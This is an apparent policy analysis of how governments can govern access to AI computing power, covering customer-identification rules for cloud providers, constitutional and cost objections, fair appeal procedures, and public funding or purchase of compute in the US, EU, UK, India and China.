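California's SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify certain customers, whether American or foreign. It covered clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. When a customer used enough of the cluster to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose, and judge whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to keep records for seven years, show them to the state's attorney general on request and be able to shut down the customer's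 machines promptly. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them.

| Measure | Whose identity it requires somebody to check | Does it cover an American company renting chips at home? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department's KYC proposal | Foreign customers and foreign owners | Only to confirm that the company is American | Apparently never completed |
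| January 2026 chip export policy | Remote users of certain chips in China | No | In force |
| November 2026 remote access rule | Customers of data centres abroad | No | In force, open for comment |
| Remote Access Security Act | Foreign users, under rules still to be written | No | Passed the House but apparently not the Senate |
| SB 1047 | Any customer able to train a very large model | Yes | Vetoed in 2024 |

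The difference between the rules for foreign and American customers comes largely from the limits of presidential power. A president can use emergency powers and export law to control dealings with foreigners, but Heim and colleagues think that overseeing American customers properly would probably require a new act of Congress. They favour such an act because American developers can also build dangerous models.

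There is a reasonable argument for starting with foreign customers. American police can search an American company's offices and arrest its managers, but they can do neither in a country that won't cooperate, so checking foreign customers before they get access is more valuable. But police also need to know whom to investigate at home, and if an American customer gave a false name, a warrant for the provider's records would produce that false name. Excluding Americans also saves providers less work than it appears to, since the 2024 proposal required them to take reasonable care to verify a customer's claim to be American.

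### Would reporting violate customers' rights?

Lu (2025) argues in *Compute Monitoring* that the US Constitution allows the government to collect basic usage records from providers but may well bar it from requiring providers to inspect customers' work.

The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. The Supreme Court decided in 1979 that it doesn't protect the telephone numbers a person dials, because the caller gives them to the telephone company. Lu thinks courts would treat the number of chips a customer rents, and for how long, much the same way. An encrypted model is different, because the customer has tried to keep it private and the provider has usually promised not to look at it. If a law made the provider search it, a court might treat the provider as an agent of the government, and the search would normally need a warrant.

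In Lu's view, the 2024 proposal probably avoided this problem because providers had to report only what they already knew. Automatic screening is riskier. In cases about images of child abuse, two federal appeals courts held that officials acted unlawfully when they opened files that a company's software had flagged but no employee had viewed, while two others allowed it. A provider that forwarded a customer's data because of a software warning could therefore make the evidence inadmissible at a later trial.

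The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts often let it require businesses to disclose plain facts, such as the date and size of a training run. Lu doubts that they would be as lenient about a duty to judge whether a model could help with cyberattacks, since that is partly a matter of opinion. This objection to the 2024 proposal would have been weaker if the Commerce Department had published its planned technical conditions for deciding which models counted. A provider could then have compared a customer's training run with the published figures.

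Lu also argues that forcing a provider to write software that breaks its own encryption would be compelled speech. This claim is less certain. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted help unlocking a gunman's phone, but the FBI got in another way and the court never settled the question. Since 1994 Congress has required telephone companies to build networks that police can lawfully wiretap. But that law doesn't make the companies decrypt messages they don't hold the key to, so it offers only limited support for a duty to break into customers' encrypted models.

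These objections are much stronger against inspecting customers' models than against asking customers for their names. But Lu accepts that a scheme limited to usage records gives regulators less useful information.

Reporting foreign customers to the US government also raises privacy problems abroad. The European Court of Justice has struck down two agreements for sending personal data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could report a European customer to that customer's government, which would share some information with the US government.

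### The cost to small providers

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, a trade group whose members include small hosting companies, objected to the burden of the 2024 proposal. Heim and colleagues cite similar criticism from a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, which doubted that checking all foreign customers would do much to prevent cyberattacks and feared that it would make American providers less competitive.

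The objection is convincing for cheap services. If a company rents out small servers for $10 a month and each identity check costs $5, the check takes half of the first month's revenue. Some honest customers will also leave if they are asked for a passport. But a customer renting 10,000 AI chips at $5 an hour each pays $50,000 an hour, so even a $20,000 investigation would cost less than half an hour's rent.

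A threshold based on the amount of computing a customer uses would solve most of this problem. It would mean five investigations for a small AI cloud with five large customers and none for a web host with 50,000 tiny ones. But it would fail to serve much of the 2021 order's purpose, because criminals can attack a bank with a few ordinary servers. A government that wanted to catch them would need a separate rule, and would have to show that the rule justified the burden on everyone else.

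### Companies that supply themselves

When Google trains Gemini on its own chips, there is no customer to identify. Checks that applied only to rented machines would raise costs for start-ups that rent but leave out Google, which has more AI chips than anyone else. They could therefore miss some of the largest training runs and strengthen the largest firms.

Heim and colleagues would treat a company's internal use like a customer's. They also worry about close partners, such as Amazon and Anthropic, because both gain when the developer's work goes quickly and neither gains from reporting a problem. Their remedies include surprise inspections, a register of advanced chips, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps licences for providers. Biden's order required owners of the largest clusters to report each cluster's location and computing power, but that requirement ended with the order.

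A duty to report could instead apply to whoever operates a cluster above a certain size, whether the user is a customer, a subsidiary or the operator's own laboratory. When the operator and the user are the same company, the reports would need outside checks, since nobody outside the company would otherwise notice a false one.

### From training to use

Both SB 1047 and Biden's order focused on how much computing a developer used to train a model. That focus misses harm from a smaller model, or from a large one trained years ago that a criminal now runs on thousands of machines. A rule about training would also leave out the large share of computing used to serve users.

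Providers can estimate how much inference a customer runs, but a fraudster's chatbot and a bank's may look identical to them. Heim and colleagues suggest that rules on use could depend on how many people a model serves, whether it can reach the internet and how closely humans supervise it. A provider can't reliably determine the level of human supervision from its metering data, so the developer would have to report it.

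The November 2026 export rule works better after this change because its threshold is based on the capacity a data centre supplies, not the operations in one training run. Capacity that a Chinese company used only to run a finished model would count towards the limit too. The same approach at home would require providers to identify every large customer, including many retailers and banks with nothing to hide, but nobody would have to guess what the customers' models can do.

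The case for requiring providers to identify customers who rent very large amounts of computing power is fairly strong, since the checks are cheap and the records already exist. Requiring providers to report suspicious models is harder to justify, because they can't see what would make a model suspicious.

### How to refuse a customer fairly

If a provider can be fined for accepting a dangerous customer but loses little by rejecting an honest one, it will probably reject too many honest customers. Banks with similar incentives have closed the accounts of money-transfer companies and of charities working in war zones. A cloud company might likewise turn away a start-up with a large foreign investor because investigating the investor is too much trouble. It could also use safety as an excuse to turn away a competitor.

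The 2024 proposal would require providers to have procedures for dealing with customers whose identity they can't verify, including some form of redress, but it leaves the details to the providers and sets no deadlines. Heim and colleagues say only that an enforcement scheme should include "a process for appeal and corrective action".

Air travel offers a precedent. In 2014 a federal judge ruled that the American government had violated the rights of passengers on its no-fly list because it wouldn't confirm that they were on the list or tell them why. The government then began confirming their status to American passengers on the list and, where security allowed, giving them some reasons. An appeals court accepted the new procedure in 2019. Private providers don't have the same constitutional duty, so Congress would have to write this protection into the law that requires them to screen customers.

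A law can require providers both to screen customers and to serve them if it limits the grounds for refusal, much as safety rules specified which explosives railways could refuse. The original version of SB 1047 combined the two duties. It would have required cluster operators to identify customers, publish uniform prices and avoid unlawful discrimination in granting access, though they could have given universities and non-commercial researchers better terms.

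Suppose a Canadian biology start-up asks for 5,000 chips for two months, and the provider can't establish who owns 30 percent of the company. Under a fair procedure, the provider would have published its criteria in advance and would tell the start-up within five working days which documents were missing. If it then refused the request, it would give written reasons that cited one of the published criteria. An employee who hadn't made the decision would review it within ten working days, and an independent body would rule on any further appeal within another fifteen. If the refusal was based on secret intelligence, the independent body would see it even if the start-up couldn't.

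An emergency suspension during an attack would need a review within a day or two. The law could protect a provider from lawsuits if it followed the published criteria in good faith. The law would also need to stop the provider's own AI teams from seeing the information collected in these checks, because a customer's stated purpose may reveal its next product.

The provider would have to keep the start-up's place in the queue during the appeal. Otherwise the start-up could win after six weeks and find that the chips had gone to another customer.

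## What can governments gain by funding, buying or building compute?

A government can spend money to increase the supply of computing power, which reserving access for start-ups doesn't do. It can help companies build capacity, buy computing time in advance or own machines. Spending also lets it set terms without creating a regulator, but only for companies that want the money.

### Loans, guarantees, tax relief and land

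In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested that the US government might guarantee some of the borrowing for AI data centres. After public criticism, she said industry and government should each play their part. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) argues that any such help should require companies to offer their capacity on open, non-discriminatory terms. It cites American railways, which received public help decades before Congress regulated them.

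The Pacific Railway Act of 1862 gave railway companies alternate one-mile squares of public land along their tracks, along with 30-year government loans. The companies also sold private bonds secured on the same assets. In return for the land and loans, they had to carry government freight and passengers cheaply. The Act did not promise settlers low rates, and those in towns with only one line paid whatever the railway charged.

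Congress set some rules for the railways' conduct. The 1862 Act let Congress cut fares if the line earned more than 10 percent on its cost, and an 1864 amendment barred connecting lines from discriminating against one another. But no federal agency was responsible for hearing farmers' complaints until 1887. The clause that worked best gave the government itself cheap rates, some of which lasted until 1946. A House committee estimated in 1945 that these rates had probably saved the government more than $900 million, about twice what the railways had gained from the land.

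A modern agreement could include several conditions, each with a weak point.

| Condition | What the agreement might say | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved capacity | Universities and hospitals get 2,500 of 100,000 accelerators at cost | The provider gives them its oldest chips |
| Open terms | Outside customers can rent the rest at published prices | The provider sells it all on long contracts before opening |
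| Reporting | The provider reports how much it uses, rents out and leaves idle | Nobody checks the figures |
| Public share of gains | The government receives shares or part of the profits | The government now profits from high prices |

An hour on a chip goes to one customer or another, so Brookings' description of computing capacity as something people can share without using it up fits software but not chips. Open terms alone therefore wouldn't settle whom a subsidised provider should serve in a shortage, which is a reason to specify reserved capacity separately.

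How much a government can ask for in return for its help depends on what that help is worth to the builder. Suppose a builder borrows $3 billion towards the imaginary $4 billion block of 100,000 accelerators, and a government guarantee cuts its interest rate by two percentage points, saving it $60 million a year. At the cost-based price worked out earlier, $2.57 an hour, that would pay for about 23 million hours, or roughly 2,700 accelerators running all year. If officials demanded 10,000 accelerators free, the builder would do better to borrow without the guarantee. If the builder failed, taxpayers could owe up to $3 billion, with ageing chips as security. Amazon already borrows cheaply and would gain little from a guarantee, so any conditions would mostly bind specialised AI clouds.

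Governments' existing agreements with companies tend to set conditions on investment and jobs. Virginia has exempted data centre equipment from sales tax for companies that sign an agreement to invest at least $150 million, normally create 50 jobs and report on their progress. The exemption saved companies about $928 million in the 2023 financial year. The reports cover jobs and investment, so they don't show who uses the machines. The federal government obtained a share of gains in August 2025, when it turned $8.9 billion of support for Intel into about a tenth of the company's shares, but Intel makes chips and doesn't run a large cloud.

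The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) directs the Commerce Department to offer large data centre projects financial support, which could include loans, guarantees, grants and tax incentives. It also directs other departments to make federal land available. Projects qualify mainly by their size and cost, and the order doesn't require their owners to reserve any capacity for the public.

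### Buying computing time in advance

A government that buys compute can ask for the same terms as any large customer: a discount, reserved machines, security checks, usage reports and help moving its work elsewhere. It has the most leverage before it signs the contract, and much less once its hospitals and courts depend on the supplier.

The EU has written public terms into a very large purchase of this kind. It wants private consortia to build up to seven "AI gigafactories", four with at least 75,000 H100-equivalent chips and three with at least 100,000. European countries buy supercomputers together through a body called EuroHPC JU, whose *Tender Specifications* (2026) estimates that each gigafactory will cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion. Private investors pay to build and run the gigafactories. Once a site opens, the EU and national governments buy a guaranteed share of its computing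 time over five years.

The EU can pay at most 17 percent of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and national governments must at least match its payments. In the first phase, a medium-sized site with 25,000 chips would receive €200 million of public money in total. At a hypothetical price of €2 per chip-hour, that would buy 100 million chip-hours, equivalent to running about 2,300 chips, or 9 percent of the site's total, for five years. The tender calls for managed services as well as bare chips, which would raise the price and reduce the number of hours.

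The public buyers also get some control over the other 91 percent. Substantial changes of ownership and any foreign customer who raises security concerns need approval from a "public governance body", which also monitors what types of users have access. No American agency can ask this much of a private provider. But the consortium decides which commercial customers to serve first, and it only has to give the public buyers a single large block of machines "on a best-efforts basis".

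American hyperscalers may rent capacity in the gigafactories and resell it under their own control. When they do, they are exempt from many of the rules meant to keep the sites under European authority, though customer screening still applies. EAIF (2026), an industry group, had asked the EU to reserve the capacity for European users. Open Future points out in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) that the companies able to fill such sites are probably the ones whose dominance Europe wants to reduce. The tender addresses this by requiring bidders to plan to bring in a wider range of European customers over time.

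None of the EU's planned AI gigafactories exists yet. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) describes a €30 billion programme, with about €10 billion from governments and the rest from investors. The EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion, which national governments must match, according to *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (Open Future, 2026). The remainder depends on an EU budget that member states haven't agreed.

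*Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (Economía Digital, 2026) reports that in October the Commission moved the original deadline from 12 November to 3 December after receiving no bids. Bidders often wait until the last moment, so the lack of bids is weak evidence that they lack interest. Nokia, Telia, Nscale and two other firms were preparing a Nordic-Baltic bid in mid-November, according to *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026). The deadline for medium-sized sites has since moved again, to February 2027, because some governments needed more time to approve their share of the money (EuroHPC JU, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). Winners then have up to 18 months to open their sites. If world capacity keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow about sixfold in that time.

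### Putting the government's orders first

The US government can sometimes have its orders filled before those of other customers. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and prioritise them when necessary for national defence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). An agency gives its order a priority rating, which the supplier passes on to its own suppliers, so the rating on an order for cloud services could extend to a chip maker. The Act also protects companies from paying damages for contracts they break to comply.

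If a provider has rented out all 100 of its units and the army places a rated order for 30, the provider has to supply them, but the Act doesn't tell it to take them from an advertising company before a hospital. A hospital's order would get priority only if the government decided that the order served national defence, a term Congress has defined broadly enough to include emergency preparedness.

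The government is not publicly known to have used this power to take AI capacity from a cloud company's other customers, but agencies don't usually publicise individual ratings, so it may have happened. President Biden's reporting duty for owners of large clusters relied on a different part of the Act, which lets officials demand information from industry. In February 2026 a Pentagon ultimatum to Anthropic brought the Act into a dispute about the terms for military use of its models, rather than about who gets chips. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) explains the background.

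The Act has also affected compute indirectly, through the power grid. In *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid*, Boudreau (2026) reports that the Energy Department is using money from the Act to get more out of existing power lines. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) objects that presidents of both parties now use a wartime law to subsidise favoured industries. The objection is fair, and it would be stronger against an order that took machines from paying customers.

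Most of the Act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, a bill in Congress would extend them for five years and set conditions for using priority orders. If the powers lapse, agencies can't issue new priority-rated contracts, as the law firm Haynes Boone explained after an earlier lapse in 2025.

### What public programmes have delivered

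Governments can also provide computing directly to people who can't afford the market price. Their programmes differ a good deal in who owns the machines.

| Programme | Size and public money | Who may apply | Who decides | Delivered by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource | Shared government and donated capacity; $100 million for related regional hubs | Mainly researchers and teachers | The National Science Foundation and its partners | A pilot since 2024 and a new operations centre |
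| EU AI factories | €2.6 billion; 19 sites in 16 countries | Researchers, companies and public bodies | EuroHPC JU and the host countries | Several working supercomputers |
| EU gigafactories | At least €2 billion planned for the first phase | Public-interest users for the public share, paying customers for the rest | Public buyers and private operators | Nothing yet |
| UK AI Research Resource | £250 million for the first stage | Researchers, companies and public bodies | Public research funders, and a state-backed fund for start-ups | Two supercomputers and 414 university projects |
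| California's CalCompute | No fixed size or budget | Not settled | A planning group, then the legislature | A plan due by January 2027 |
| India's subsidised chips | About $0.5 billion for computing | Start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies | The government's IndiaAI programme | More than 38,000 chips by the end of 2025 |

In 2023 a federal task force proposed that Congress spend $2.6 billion over six years on the American programme. The National Science Foundation (NSF) instead started a pilot that relied heavily on existing government machines and on gifts from companies, including $30 million of computing and software from Nvidia. In September 2026 the NSF announced an operations centre, which the University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will run together (Jamison, 2026, *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*). The regional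 programme will begin with ten hubs (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*).

Europe has more machines of its own. The most powerful, JUPITER in Germany, has the equivalent of about 24,000 H100s and ranks among the world's ten fastest supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). The AI factory figures also come from EuroHPC JU.

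The public sums in the table total roughly $6 billion over several years. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion in 2026 alone. At that rate, it would spend $6 billion in about ten days and the equivalent of Britain's £250 million in about 13 hours. Even if all seven gigafactories reach their minimum size, they will have a total of 600,000 H100 equivalents, about an eighth of what Google owned at the end of 2025.

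### Does public compute lower private prices?

In the 1930s President Franklin Roosevelt wanted public power stations to serve as a "yardstick" for private ones. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company that Congress created in 1933, charged households far less than the national average. Nearby private companies cut their prices, although electricity was getting cheaper anyway. They complained that cheap public money gave the authority an advantage. The authority could put pressure on them because a whole town could switch from its private supplier to the authority.

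An AI start-up can't move its business to a British public supercomputer in the same way, because it has to apply for a limited amount of time and can't run a growing commercial service on a temporary grant. Cloud companies therefore have little reason to cut prices in response to public supercomputers. Public compute mostly serves people the market neglects. According to a survey described in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026), national facilities supply just under a third of the advanced computing that British academics use. The survey probably over-represented people who already used those facilities.

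India has come closer to influencing prices by acting as a buyer. Its government invited private cloud companies to bid, asked them to match the lowest offer for each type of chip, and covered up to 40 percent of approved users' bills. By late 2025, officials put the average price at about 65 rupees, or 75 cents, an hour. That average covers many types of chip, so it can't be compared directly with the $6 an hour that a B200 cost in October 2026. The low price also applies only to approved users, and a provider could try to make up the difference by charging others more.

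### Does it depend on the same companies?

A government that owns its computing power doesn't depend on a cloud company, but it usually still depends on a chip maker. JUPITER and Britain's Isambard-AI both run on Nvidia chips. The gigafactories will use American chips too, Stan notes, though the tender encourages bidders to introduce European ones in the second phase. If Nvidia's chips sold out, a public laboratory would have to wait, probably behind customers with larger orders.

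A public owner still gains something by choosing who uses the machines. The American pilot is in a weaker position because companies lend it part of its capacity and could decide not to renew. Klosowski (2026), in *US should help hospitals and universities build AI*, suggests that universities could contribute spare time on their own computers and agree on what each gets back. The pilot would then rely less on donors, but idle university machines are unlikely to add up to a cluster that can train a large model.

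### Obsolescence, politics and waste

Isambard-AI was the world's eleventh most powerful supercomputer in November 2025 and the fifteenth a year later. Dawn, the programme's other machine, fell from 92nd to 117th. Both can still do the work they did before, so the lower rankings may not matter to a university that needs fifty chips. But if the programme's whole £250 million had bought equipment that lasts five years, the government would have to spend £50 million a year to replace it. Britain has promised more than £1 billion to make the programme twenty times larger by 2030.

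Buying computing time instead of machines moves some of this risk to the private owner. Under the gigafactory tender, the price of a given amount of computing can't rise between the first and second phases. The public buyer could still overpay if market prices fall much faster than the contract price.

Politics can influence where machines go. A gigafactory needs a national government that will match the EU's money, so a good site in a country with a tight budget may lose to a worse one elsewhere. According to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, eighteen countries have signed the joint purchasing agreement, but there are at most seven projects. The tender lets one project have sites in several countries, which may satisfy more governments but spreads the chips more thinly. It limits this by requiring at least one full-sized site.

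Officials also have to choose between users. On Snellius, the Dutch national supercomputer, the national research council judges applications for large amounts of time and the operator, SURF, handles small ones. Institutions can also pay for access or invest in the machine. *Allocating Access to Quantum Computing* (Lane, Mittal and Torres-Knoop, 2026) proposes a procedure for a small quantum computer that SURF is adding to Snellius. Under this procedure, the operator first works out what the law and its contracts allow, then states its values and identifies where they conflict. It consults the people affected, including users, before deciding on the access policy itself.

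Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, would go further by letting the people who depend on a shared resource help to change its rules. This might protect small users from official favouritism, although existing users would have a reason to keep newcomers out. Under either approach, a hospital research group would know where to apply and what the criteria were, something it rarely knows when a cloud company rations its chips.

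The British evidence on waste is mostly favourable but not very strong. The consultants London Economics praised how quickly the government set up both supercomputers. About two-fifths of users said access had led to new innovations, products or services, though nobody knows how many would have managed without it. A companion report estimates that British public spending on AI compute returns £6 for every £1. The government commissioned both reports, and such a high return depends heavily on guesses about what research will eventually be worth.

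Forecasts of demand deserve even more caution. According to Salmon, a third government-commissioned report, by Technopolis, puts current British demand at 33 billion to 40 billion H100 hours a year. That would take about 4 million H100s running continuously, nearly as many as Google's entire stock at the end of 2025. The report also says that national programmes meet about 15 percent of the demand, which would require more than half a million chips, whereas Isambard-AI has about 5,400. Using these figures to decide how much to build could waste a great deal of money.

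### China's planned data centres

China's government has gone much further in deciding where computing should be. In 2022 it approved eight regional hubs under a programme called Eastern Data, Western Computing. It wanted data centres to move from crowded coastal cities to provinces such as Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, where land and power were cheaper. Local governments and companies announced hundreds of projects over the next few years.

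Many of them found too few customers. *MIT Technology Review* reported in March 2025, citing Chinese media, that up to 80 percent of newly built computing capacity was idle. In July, Reuters reported that data centres were running at only about 20 to 30 percent of capacity. When a data centre runs at 30 percent of capacity instead of 80, the capital cost of each hour sold more than doubles, which would cancel out a large saving on land and electricity.

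The western sites were too far from coastal users for some services that need a fast response. Some projects combined chips that didn't work well together, or had investors more interested in subsidies and cheap land than in running a data centre. Officials responded by examining new projects more closely and planning a national network to sell surplus computing power.

These utilisation figures come from press reports rather than a published audit, and demand for AI has grown since. Private companies overbuild too, as the falling rents and unused racks in the United States suggest. But an American lender can refuse to finance a project it doubts, whereas a local official with a construction target has a reason to go ahead. The EU has tried to avoid overbuilding by asking gigafactory bidders for letters of intent and contracts from future customers, but hyperscalers are the customers best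 able to sign large contracts years in advance.
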